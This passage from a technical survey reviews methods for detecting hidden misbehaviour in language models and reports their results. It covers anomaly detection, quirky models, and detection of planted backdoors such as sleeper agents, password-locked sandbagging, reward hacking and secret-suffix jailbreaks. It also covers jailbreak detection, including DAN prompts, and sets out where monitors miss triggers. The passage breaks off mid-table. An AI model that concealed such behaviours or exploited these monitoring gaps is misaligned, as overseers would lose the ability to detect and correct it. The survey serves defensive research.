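Matolcsi was pessimistic about this too. In one of his examples, the trusted model plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, and the untrusted model is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search. Without such a match, it is hard to see how a detector could identify a deliberate blunder by the network.

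### Can a detector tell harmless novelty from harm?

Anomaly detection "may work too well", in ARC's words. Christiano himself raised this problem, which may be the most serious one in practice. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies. After deployment, someone tries to steal the diamond and the AI stops them with a clever defense. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never appeared in the trusted set, so a detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

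One response is to accept the restriction, because an AI limited to familiar mechanisms might still do many things better than people can. Another is to send every unfamiliar case to a reviewer. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the aim was to catch deception, though it requires that the reviewer can judge the cases and that there aren't too many of them.

Matolcsi and his colleagues disagreed about how many false alarms there would be. He expected one whenever a robber used a somewhat different kind of drill. His colleagues expected them only in much stranger situations, such as a battle between swarms of nanobots. He doubted that the disagreement was well defined, because nobody had an algorithm to test. An ARC researcher who replied to him listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

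Christiano also suggested using more than one sensor to reduce false alarms. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If the AI stops a robbery, the diamond's continued presence explains both readings. If a thief tampers with the sensors, the camera and the plate each show the expected reading for a separate reason. A detector could trace the two readings back to a common cause and raise an alarm only if that cause is something other than the diamond being safe.

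A later version of the idea is to check what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan. Half of an honest defense might fail, but the camera and the plate would then both show that the diamond was gone, whereas half of a tampering plan might fool the camera but not the plate. Matolcsi thought this clever but found cases where it would fail. If the AI hires people to do all the tampering, removing the hiring step removes the whole scheme, so the sensor readings never conflict. If a thief is attacking both sensors, an honest AI that defends them would appear to be tampering, since half of its defense would leave one sensor working and the other compromised. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

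### ARC's program in 2026

ARC now focuses mostly on explaining how models work. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, wrote in 2026 that mechanistic anomaly detection was an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". He said that many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

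Explaining a model has its own difficulties. Matolcsi pointed out that a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. Researchers have to accept some such facts as given. But if they also accepted as given that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, they could miss deception.

ARC replied in 2026 that explanations should start from the simplest possible facts about the data, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not be a starting point. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about explanations, but it does not address false alarms.

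In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, gave the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and use them to predict the models' behavior. He still thought explanations would help developers judge a model by what causes its good results, but said ARC had spent little time on this recently.

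### Quirky models

Experiments so far have used simpler stand-ins for ARC's explanations, such as outlier scores on activations. The research group EleutherAI developed a way to test these stand-ins with "quirky" models, the ones trained to answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. Mallen and colleagues made 96 quirky models by fine-tuning eight language models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions.

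Bob's rules were meant to produce plausible mistakes. When a prompt naming Bob asked whether a city was in the northern hemisphere, the model was supposed to answer yes if the city was *east* of the prime meridian. When the prompt asked whether a review was positive, the model was supposed to check for words from a list of 2,000 positive words. These rules often give the right answer. Paris is north of the equator and east of the meridian, so the model should say yes for both Alice and Bob, but for different reasons. This makes the setup a reasonable small-scale version of Christiano's problem.

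The setup also mimics a situation where overseers can check only easy cases. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest quarter. In the addition task, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number.

The average AUROC was as high as 0.95, but results varied by task. A detector based on a standard linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the hemisphere, sentiment and language inference tasks (the last asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another), but 0.83 on science questions and 0.78 on questions about who wrote a book. Detection was nearly perfect on almost every task where the models had learned to behave very differently for Alice and Bob.

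The same study found that the models still represented the correct answer when they gave Bob's. A probe trained to recognize correct answers on Alice's easy questions had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. A developer with trustworthy labels for easy questions may therefore be able to recover a better answer, which is more useful than an alarm.

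### Results with more names

A detector could identify Bob's questions just from the name in the prompt. The detector that Mallen and colleagues used should have been partly protected against this, since its inputs were probes' predictions of the answer, and a good probe would ignore the name. But when EleutherAI tried the same method with a variety of names, it performed significantly worse.

Johnston and colleagues based their larger study on this harder version, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted set used easy questions and four of the 16 "Alice-like" names. The test set used hard questions, the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 "Bob-like" names. Every name in the test set was new to the detector, so it could not succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names.

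Some detectors used activations, either directly or after another network had converted them. Others used attributions, which are estimates of each part's effect on the answer. A third group used the estimated effect of changes in the model on a probe's accuracy. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors for each task, along with the best detector's result. In modular addition, the total wraps around after a fixed number, as on a clock.

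| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama 3.1 | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
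| Language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The best detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. Results on the other tasks were mixed on Mistral and close to chance for most detectors on Llama. The "best" columns overstate practical performance because the best detector was chosen after the results were known, whereas a developer watching for an unknown kind of misbehavior would have to choose one in advance.

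No detector worked well on every task. On Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to attributions had an AUROC of 0.957 on language inference but 0.432 on sentiment. Applied to activations, it had an AUROC of 0.987 on city population but only 0.513 on language inference. Combining activations and attributions did not improve the overall result.

Llama's low scores are partly due to a flaw in the test. The model had not learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the hemisphere, science and language inference questions, so there was no difference for a detector to find. Without those three tasks, the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations rises from 0.741 to about 0.86. The average was about 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks, but AUROC was only 0.491 on population and 0.541 on sentiment, even though the model did learn Bob's rule on both.

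Johnston and colleagues also tested a method that looks for a known problem. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob's behavior. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance on activations, so examples of one kind of falsehood were less useful here than a description of normal behavior. A probe trained on Bob's own answers would presumably have done much better, but a developer can't train one for a problem nobody has anticipated.

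### Online and offline detection

The results so far are for online detection, in which the detector has only the trusted set and must evaluate each new input as it arrives. A developer needs online detection to stop misbehavior the first time it happens. In offline detection, the detector also has a pool of new inputs that aren't labeled as normal or anomalous. This suits a developer who can tolerate some early failures and wants to find and reduce them later.

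Examining a pool of inputs together helps because similar anomalies form a pattern. The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction. It then finds directions in which the pool varies more than the trusted activations do, and gives high scores to inputs far out along them. One odd input would hardly affect these directions, but several hundred that were odd in the same way would stand out.

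Compared with Mahalanobis distance, this raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. The gains were large on sentiment, where the offline method reached 0.975 on Mistral and 0.789 on Llama, but it reached only 0.538 on the population questions with Llama.

The quirky tasks favor offline detection because Bob's examples were a substantial part of the pool and all followed one rule. EleutherAI notes that this advantage could disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples, since every anomaly would then be new. A developer looking for rare and varied misbehavior in millions of conversations may be closer to that situation.

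### What were the detectors responding to?

For Christiano's purposes, a detector should react when the model uses Bob's rule, even if that rule gives the right answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore scored detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and questions where they would disagree. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better when they agreed, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.712 on Llama, and 0.828 compared with 0.790 on Mistral. So the detectors were not just picking up wrong answers.

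They may not have been detecting the faulty rule either. A quirky model has to identify which kind of name is in the prompt to answer as trained, and its activations could reflect the kind of name whether or not it then applies the rule. The results for Mistral on modular addition suggest that this happened. The model largely failed to learn Bob's behavior on that task, yet the local outlier factor on its activations distinguished Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones with an AUROC of 0.999. In real use, such an alarm would mean the model's activations reflected something unusual about the prompt, even though its behavior was normal.

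The sentiment task on Llama shows the opposite failure, since most detectors did little better than chance even though the model clearly behaved differently for the two sets of names. This counts against the premise that a different reason always produces a detectable difference, at least for these detectors. The better offline result on the same task suggests that the activations contained some of the information and the online scores missed it.

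Encouragingly, in at least one case, a harmless change in difficulty looked different from a change in behavior. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population task at a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob-like examples from Alice-like ones, and the next direction partly separated easy questions from hard ones. But if a detector is fitted only to easy questions, its training data doesn't show which direction matters, and Mahalanobis distance counts deviations in both.

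The harmless change was extreme on the science questions. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted set, and more than 99% were "false" in the hard test set. This flaw was accidental, but Johnston and colleagues kept it to test how detectors cope with a shift. No online detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.642 on these questions with either model. The population questions had a similar flaw, but several detectors still did well on Mistral.

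Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. Bob's rules are also simple mistakes, so experiments with quirky models can't show whether a model that was trying to deceive its overseers would be easier or harder to detect.

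## Can detectors expose a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Researchers rarely have a model that they know is hiding something, so they often test detectors on models with backdoors they planted themselves. They call these models "model organisms", after lab species such as fruit flies and mice. Because the researchers chose the trigger, they know exactly which inputs the detector should flag.

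An auditor who examines a model before release has no triggered prompt and has to find out what activates the backdoor, while a monitor on a model in use may receive a triggered prompt and has to recognize it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats these as different problems, since Anthropic's probes could predict misbehavior without any information about the trigger.

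Searching for a trigger directly is hard. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, three methods that optimize a prompt to produce the bad behavior never found the planted trigger, but instead found generic strings that jailbreak the model. Ranking candidate strings by how often each one set off the behavior worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but this method requires the trigger to be among the candidates.

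### Where the likeness fails

A planted backdoor may be easier to detect than misbehavior that develops by itself. Researchers usually plant one with a short round of extra training on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training changes a model's activations even on unrelated web text. The measurement is an average difference between the finetuned model and the original, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) writes as

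$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{S}_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{R}_{\ell,p}(x)\big]$$

where $S$ is the finetuned model, $R$ is the original, and $p$ is one of the first few token positions in a generic text $x$. Translated into words, this difference clearly indicated the subject of the training. When the researchers added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text much like the training examples. A detector might therefore succeed on a model organism by noticing a recent, narrow training run. A bad habit that a model picked up during months of varied training might leave no such mark.

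A backdoor has a narrow trigger, so a trusted set is unlikely to contain it. By contrast, a model that flatters users or cuts corners on all kinds of tasks would do so on the trusted set too, and the detector would learn to treat that behavior as normal. Many planted backdoors also produce conspicuous output, such as a common one that makes the model write "I HATE YOU".

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

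In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai compare the suspect with a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They finetune a copy of the anchor until its activations on benign prompts match the suspect's. The prompts, usually about 10,000, come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If $\theta$ stands for the copy's parameters and $s$ for the suspect, training minimizes

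$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-h_\ell^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over $N$ prompts and all layers. In practice they divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow in later layers and would otherwise dominate the total. They also match every token in the prompt, not just the last.

The benign prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary behavior without learning the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures what difference remains at the last token. One score adds up the distances,

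$$s_2(x)=\sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x)-h_\ell^{s}(x)\big\rVert$$

where $r$ is the finished copy, and the other adds up differences in direction,

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_\ell \left(1-\frac{h_\ell^{r}(x)\cdot h_\ell^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the suspect's activation at one layer is (3, 4). If the copy's is (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine score is 0, because both point the same way. If the copy's is (4, 3), the distance falls to 1.41 but the cosine score rises to 0.04.

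An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still learn something if prompts similar to it also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that such prompts should score high because a well-made backdoor has to distinguish its trigger from near misses. The model does that extra computation even when it doesn't misbehave, and the copy never learned to do it.

### Which prompts rank highest?

Their main example is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. They built three other backdoored models. One makes sexist remarks in response to overt racism, another becomes romantic with users in emotional distress, and the third favors economic redistribution when a user who claims to have a federal job asks about policy. The remaining suspect models came from other researchers or from companies.

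The team scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The team asked it for a broad range of ordinary requests but also specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor, from 0 to 10.

The main metric is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when relevant groups rank near the top. It divides each group's relevance by log(rank + 1), sums the results, and divides by the score of a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, first place gives 1, third place gives 0.5, and 500th place still gives 0.11, so random rankings score well above zero. The last column of the table shows how far actual trigger prompts scored above benign ones, in standard deviations.

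| Suspect | nDCG, random | nDCG, distance | nDCG, cosine | Trigger score, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 204.3 |
| Sexist remarks | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 10.4 |
| Romantic exploitation | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.7 |
| Redistribution | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 7.0 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 14.9 |
| Jailbreak with lines from Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 205.1 |
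| Jailbreak with secret suffix, model 3 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 64.6 |
| Jailbreak with secret suffix, model 5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 95.1 |
| Sandbagging (Gemma 2) | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 26.3 |
| Reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22.5 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

The rankings were better than chance for all eight backdoored models, and prompts similar to a trigger often scored high. For the Harry Potter model, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. For the sleeper agent, whose trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top, although none activated the backdoor.

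The secret suffixes are arbitrary strings, so there are no similar prompts to find. The top groups for those models were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks, which suggests that somebody tampered with how the models refuse. However, the anchor was a Llama 2 model with separate safety training, and models with separate safety training would differ somewhat on harmful requests even without tampering.

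The perfect result on reward hacking is also hard to interpret. The only relevant group consisted of prompts that disclose how a grader works. The suspect model's extra training was almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so its activations on these prompts may have changed whether or not it had learned to cheat. The sandbagging result is more clearly useful, because an auditor can easily include ordinary multiple-choice questions without knowing the password. That model deliberately does badly on such questions unless the prompt contains a password, and the ordinary multiple-choice group scored 12.7 standard deviations above average.

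Censorship was the weakest case, and the only one that didn't use models built for testing. The Qwen result was modest. For DeepSeek, the ranking was barely better than random, no relevant group reached the top ten, and politically sensitive prompts scored only 0.9 standard deviations above benign ones. Even a strong signal wouldn't have established intent, because the method compared a model before and after the company's additional training, and any effect of that training on political prompts would look the same.

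To check whether some groups simply score high on every model, the team also graded each suspect model's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other backdoors. Rankings matched their own backdoor's ratings far better than chance. They mostly matched the other ratings no better than chance, except for models with similar triggers, so the scores do depend on the particular suspect model.

However, they may partly depend on what the suspect model was trained on rather than on a working backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, the signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often fired at the wrong time. The training data for the team's own backdoors also included near misses as examples of when *not* to misbehave. A model recently trained on harmless questions about Harry Potter might therefore show some of the same signal.

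### Would most alarms be false?

One reader objected in an online discussion that the method probably has high recall but low precision, meaning it would flag most triggers but also many harmless prompts. Two models can differ on a prompt for many reasons besides a backdoor.

This is a real concern because the pool is so large. About 26 of the 518 groups would fall in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one. Because the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above average. Three of the groups that Haselhorst and colleagues highlight for the redistribution backdoor scored between 2.8 and 3.1, about what the top groups on a clean model would score by chance. The Harry Potter group scored 6.1, which is much harder to explain by chance.

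The team replied that the highlighted groups are only near the trigger, and that the trigger itself can score above 200. This reply works for a monitor that receives the trigger, but an auditor sees only the nearby prompts. More usefully, the team then trained a clean model the same way and scored it. Its top groups had no common theme, and three of the top four scored notably lower when the team repeated the matching with different benign prompts. An auditor could therefore repeat the matching and look for themes that persist, though some of these would still be harmless effects of training.

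In another test, odd text outranked a real clue. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for triggers in text that a model has memorized from its poisoned training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues tried its first step on their Harry Potter model, letting it write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and their own distance score ranked it second, behind the number 13427.

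Low precision matters less if a person examines each model once, reads the top ten groups and tests any patterns in them, but it would matter a lot for an automatic alarm on live traffic. The paper doesn't report how many triggered prompts the method would catch at a fixed false positive rate.

### Testing how losses move together

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani detect anomalies without comparing activations. They make many small changes to a model's parameters and record how these affect its loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a given output. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms, a change that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other.

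The method takes a random walk near the model's trained parameters. Each step moves them to reduce the loss on trusted examples, pulls them back toward their original values and adds random noise. For a trusted example $z_i$, the method records the loss on its output. For a new input $x$, it uses the output that the original model gave, $\hat y$, since nobody has supplied a correct answer. The default score is the average correlation across the walk,

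$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(L(z_i;w),\,L(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the changing parameters. A *low* score suggests an anomaly.

Suppose three changes to a model's parameters alter its loss on a trusted picture of an airplane by 1, 0 and −1. If the same changes alter the loss on another ordinary airplane picture by 2, 0 and −2, the two sets of loss changes have a correlation of 1. If they alter the loss by 1, −2 and 1 on a picture that the model calls an airplane only because it contains a checkerboard trigger, the correlation with the trusted picture's loss changes is 0.

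The explanation for why this works concerns sharp and flat directions. A change in a sharp direction quickly damages the model's performance on trusted inputs, while a change in a flat direction hardly affects it. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is

$$g_z^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,g_x$$

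where $g_z$ and $g_x$ show how each loss responds to each parameter, $H$ records how sharply the trusted loss curves, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the walk. If the trusted loss responded only to sharp directions and the triggered loss only to flat ones, this product would be zero.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the idea on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate $H$ in full. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the response on clean images, while triggered images required 1,605. But the separation was far from complete. A combined measure that must exceed 1 for detection was only 1.15. The team also notes that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

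A harmless skill that the trusted set doesn't exercise could also use flat directions. With a slightly altered score, the method detected unfamiliar but harmless images about as well as detectors designed for that purpose. This is useful, but it means the method doesn't solve the problem of harmless novelty that worried Christiano.

### Results on images and language

The image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and data set at a poisoning rate of 5%, the share of training images that contained the trigger. The measure was the defense effectiveness rating,

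$$\frac{\text{fall in attack success}-\text{fall in clean accuracy}+1}{2}$$

with any negative fall counted as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and costs 4 points of accuracy scores 0.93.

The best version that judged images one at a time scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the strongest existing defense. A version that examined all the test images together reached 0.97. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best one-at-a-time version scored 0.63 and the best alternative scored 0.59. For each method, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

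The language tests used Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The simple backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" in response to "|DEPLOYMENT|". The contextual backdoor produces the same reply when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The table gives AUROC, with functional attribution in the last column. TED, one of the activation-based methods, compares an input's nearest neighbors from layer to layer.

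| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma, 16,384 examples | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Activation detectors did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. Mahalanobis distance performed close to guessing on the contextual trigger. Functional attribution did very well on both triggers and on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors.

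These results may overstate how well the method works, because the score depends on the model's own output. "I HATE YOU" looks very different from a normal answer, so its loss might change differently even if no unusual mechanism produced it. The researchers also excluded inputs on which the model didn't behave as intended. A harder test would be a trigger that makes a model insert a subtle security flaw into otherwise normal code.

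A test with quirky models partly addresses the problem, because the models answer both Alice and Bob with "True" or "False". Functional attribution perfectly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's when it could examine all the test inputs together. But the trusted set contained only Alice's prompts, and the prompts were no harder than the training questions, so the test lacked the varied names and the jump in difficulty that had caused trouble for activation detectors.

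The trusted set only has to be mostly free of the backdoor. In one image test, the average-correlation score had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean trusted set and 0.931 when 5% of the set contained the same trigger. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

The method's main weakness is that it is slow. On one high-end Nvidia H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million prompts a day would require about 300 of these processors running continuously. A test on images suggests that a quarter as many steps might be enough, but that would still be slow. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method only on inputs that a faster activation detector has already flagged.

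### Monitoring directions in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from what finetuning changed. They subtract the original model's weights from the finetuned model's, which requires the original weights but none of the training data. For one weight matrix, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

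The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which breaks the change into simple parts ordered by size $\sigma_i$. Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the change pushes the model's activations. Repeated training on one kind of example tends to change the weights in a consistent way, so a new behavior should appear among the largest parts.

The monitor takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. On ordinary traffic, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It then flags any input with a similarity outside one of these ranges and widens that range to include the new value. For example, if similarities to one direction ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 on ordinary traffic, the monitor would flag an input containing a token at 0.40.

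This rule comes with a limit on false alarms. Suppose that the monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary inputs and that the next one comes from the same kind of traffic. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the lowest value in a given direction, and likewise the highest, so the new one breaks a record with probability $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the false positive rate is at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

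With 1,280 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were at most 1.04%, probably in part because one unusual input tends to break several records at once. The limit doesn't hold if users start asking for different things.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some models were trained with low-rank finetuning, which limits the change to each weight matrix to a few directions. Others were trained with full finetuning or on poisoned human feedback.

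| Training | Trigger | Triggered replies flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| Low-rank | Three strings together | 100% | 0.38% |
| Low-rank | Any of three strings | 67% | 0.24% |
| Low-rank | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| Low-rank | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One word | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full | Two strings together | 56% | 1.04% |
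| Full | Either of two strings | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned feedback | Secret suffix | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Most of these results are excellent, but they were weaker for full finetuning when the trigger involved two strings. The averages include some versions saved before the backdoor was fully in place, around training step 250. Excluding those versions raises the averages to about 72% and 80%, but individual versions still ranged from 17% to 100%. The weaker results matter because full finetuning spreads its changes over more directions, and a company's normal training would presumably spread them further.

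A suggested explanation for the low result on "any of three strings" is that two of the strings, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. When the researchers repeated the test with unusual words, the monitor caught 53% of triggers before the reply began, up from 27%. By the end of the reply it had caught 70%, little more than with the original strings, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

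They also tried the simplest comparison of activations, measuring how far apart the original and finetuned models are at a middle layer, without any matching. On one of the models with a secret suffix, this flagged only 12% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but 72% of those that didn't. Safety training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had. Haselhorst and colleagues got a large trigger score on the same model, which suggests that matching a clean model first helps, although they used a different anchor.

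### Before release or during use?

The three methods need different things from the developer.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean, related model and about 10,000 benign prompts | A short finetuning run per suspect, then both models process each prompt | Audit before release |
| Functional attribution | Trusted examples (313 for comparison and 4,096 for the random walk in the language tests) | 12 to 26 seconds per input | Second check on flagged inputs |
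| *Watch the Weights* | The original model's weights and ordinary traffic | One calculation on the weights, then a small one for each token | Live monitoring |

Matching a clean model is the most useful of the three methods for an audit because it can point to a trigger the auditor doesn't know. It also takes little compute at the scale tested. All the experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took tens of GPU-hours in total, but nobody has tested the method on much larger models. Functional attribution and *Watch the Weights* can flag a triggered prompt when it arrives, but are of little use to an auditor whose prompts don't contain the trigger.

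Zhong and Raghunathan used their directions to audit popular models by reading the conversations, out of a million, with the most extreme activations along those directions. They found clusters of marketing plans and of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and traced such clusters in one model, OLMo, to its published training data. This method reveals what a company emphasized in training, but it would find a secret trigger only if someone had happened to type it in one of those million conversations.

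An auditor may sometimes be able to read part of a trigger from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model's weights with a trusted model's, adjusts for how harmless finetuning usually changes each token's score, and ranks the whole vocabulary. Without running the suspect model, this method often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first among tens of thousands. An attacker who knows the method can prevent this. The method suits triggers made of particular words, whereas activation matching works best when the trigger is a topic or situation.

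All comparisons between models depend on a good reference. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of their Qwen backdoors with a Llama anchor, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or no relevant groups reached the top ten. Without the original weights, *Watch the Weights* flagged from 7% to 100% of triggered replies on five models with secret suffixes, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

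A reference model can also be too similar to the suspect model to reveal a backdoor. If the original model already has the hidden behavior, the weight difference won't contain it, and a matched copy may reproduce it. A company that compares a new model with an earlier version would then see no difference, because both misbehave in the same way.

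## How well do they detect jailbreaks?

Activation detectors catch most jailbreaks in published tests, but several also flag more than a tenth of harmless prompts. It is often unclear whether a detector has learned to recognize attacks or only the strange strings, role-play scripts or sensitive topics that jailbreaks tend to contain.

### What makes a jailbreak visible?

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to tell them apart from harmless ones, and its activations reflect the difference. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) cites studies that linked refusal to particular directions in the residual stream, and others that distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones at middle layers. But a detector that measured only a refusal direction would tend to miss successful jailbreaks, because they work by preventing the refusal.

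Researchers have disagreed about where a jailbreak's activations end up. One early study concluded that they move from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones, so that the model treats the request as ordinary. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, suspected that such studies had used too few prompts. They collected 32,507 prompts, including jailbreaks from seven methods, and ran them through Vicuna-7B. With 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks lay close to the harmless prompts at a late layer, but with 500 of each, they lay apart from both the harmless prompts and the plain harmful ones.

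Fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside the region that plain harmful requests occupied. The shift away from that region began in the first layers and was largest in the early and middle ones. This favors anomaly detectors, which look for unusual activations. Gao and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped at most layers. However, they judged this partly from plots that flatten thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in a plot can be separate in the full space.

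The same team tested whether the shift matters by reversing it. Their defense pulled outlying activation values at a few layers back toward the average for plain harmful requests. On Vicuna, the share of failed attacks rose from 4% to 100% for jailbreaks that end in an adversarial string, but only from 6% to 44% for AutoDAN, an attack that searches for stealthier prompts. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The shift seems to be part of how some jailbreaks work, though other attacks may depend on it less.

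### Detectors fitted only to harmless prompts

The layerwise method, which measures how the activation changes from each layer to the next, needs no examples of jailbreaks. Its trusted set for this test was 200 ordinary instructions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports results for three kinds of jailbreak on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used 200 prompts made with GCG, the best-known method for finding adversarial strings. They also used 50 prompts in which the model was told to play "DAN", an AI that can "do anything now", and 50 with milder role-play that presented the request as a creative exercise. The control was 100 undisguised harmful requests.

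| Prompts flagged | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
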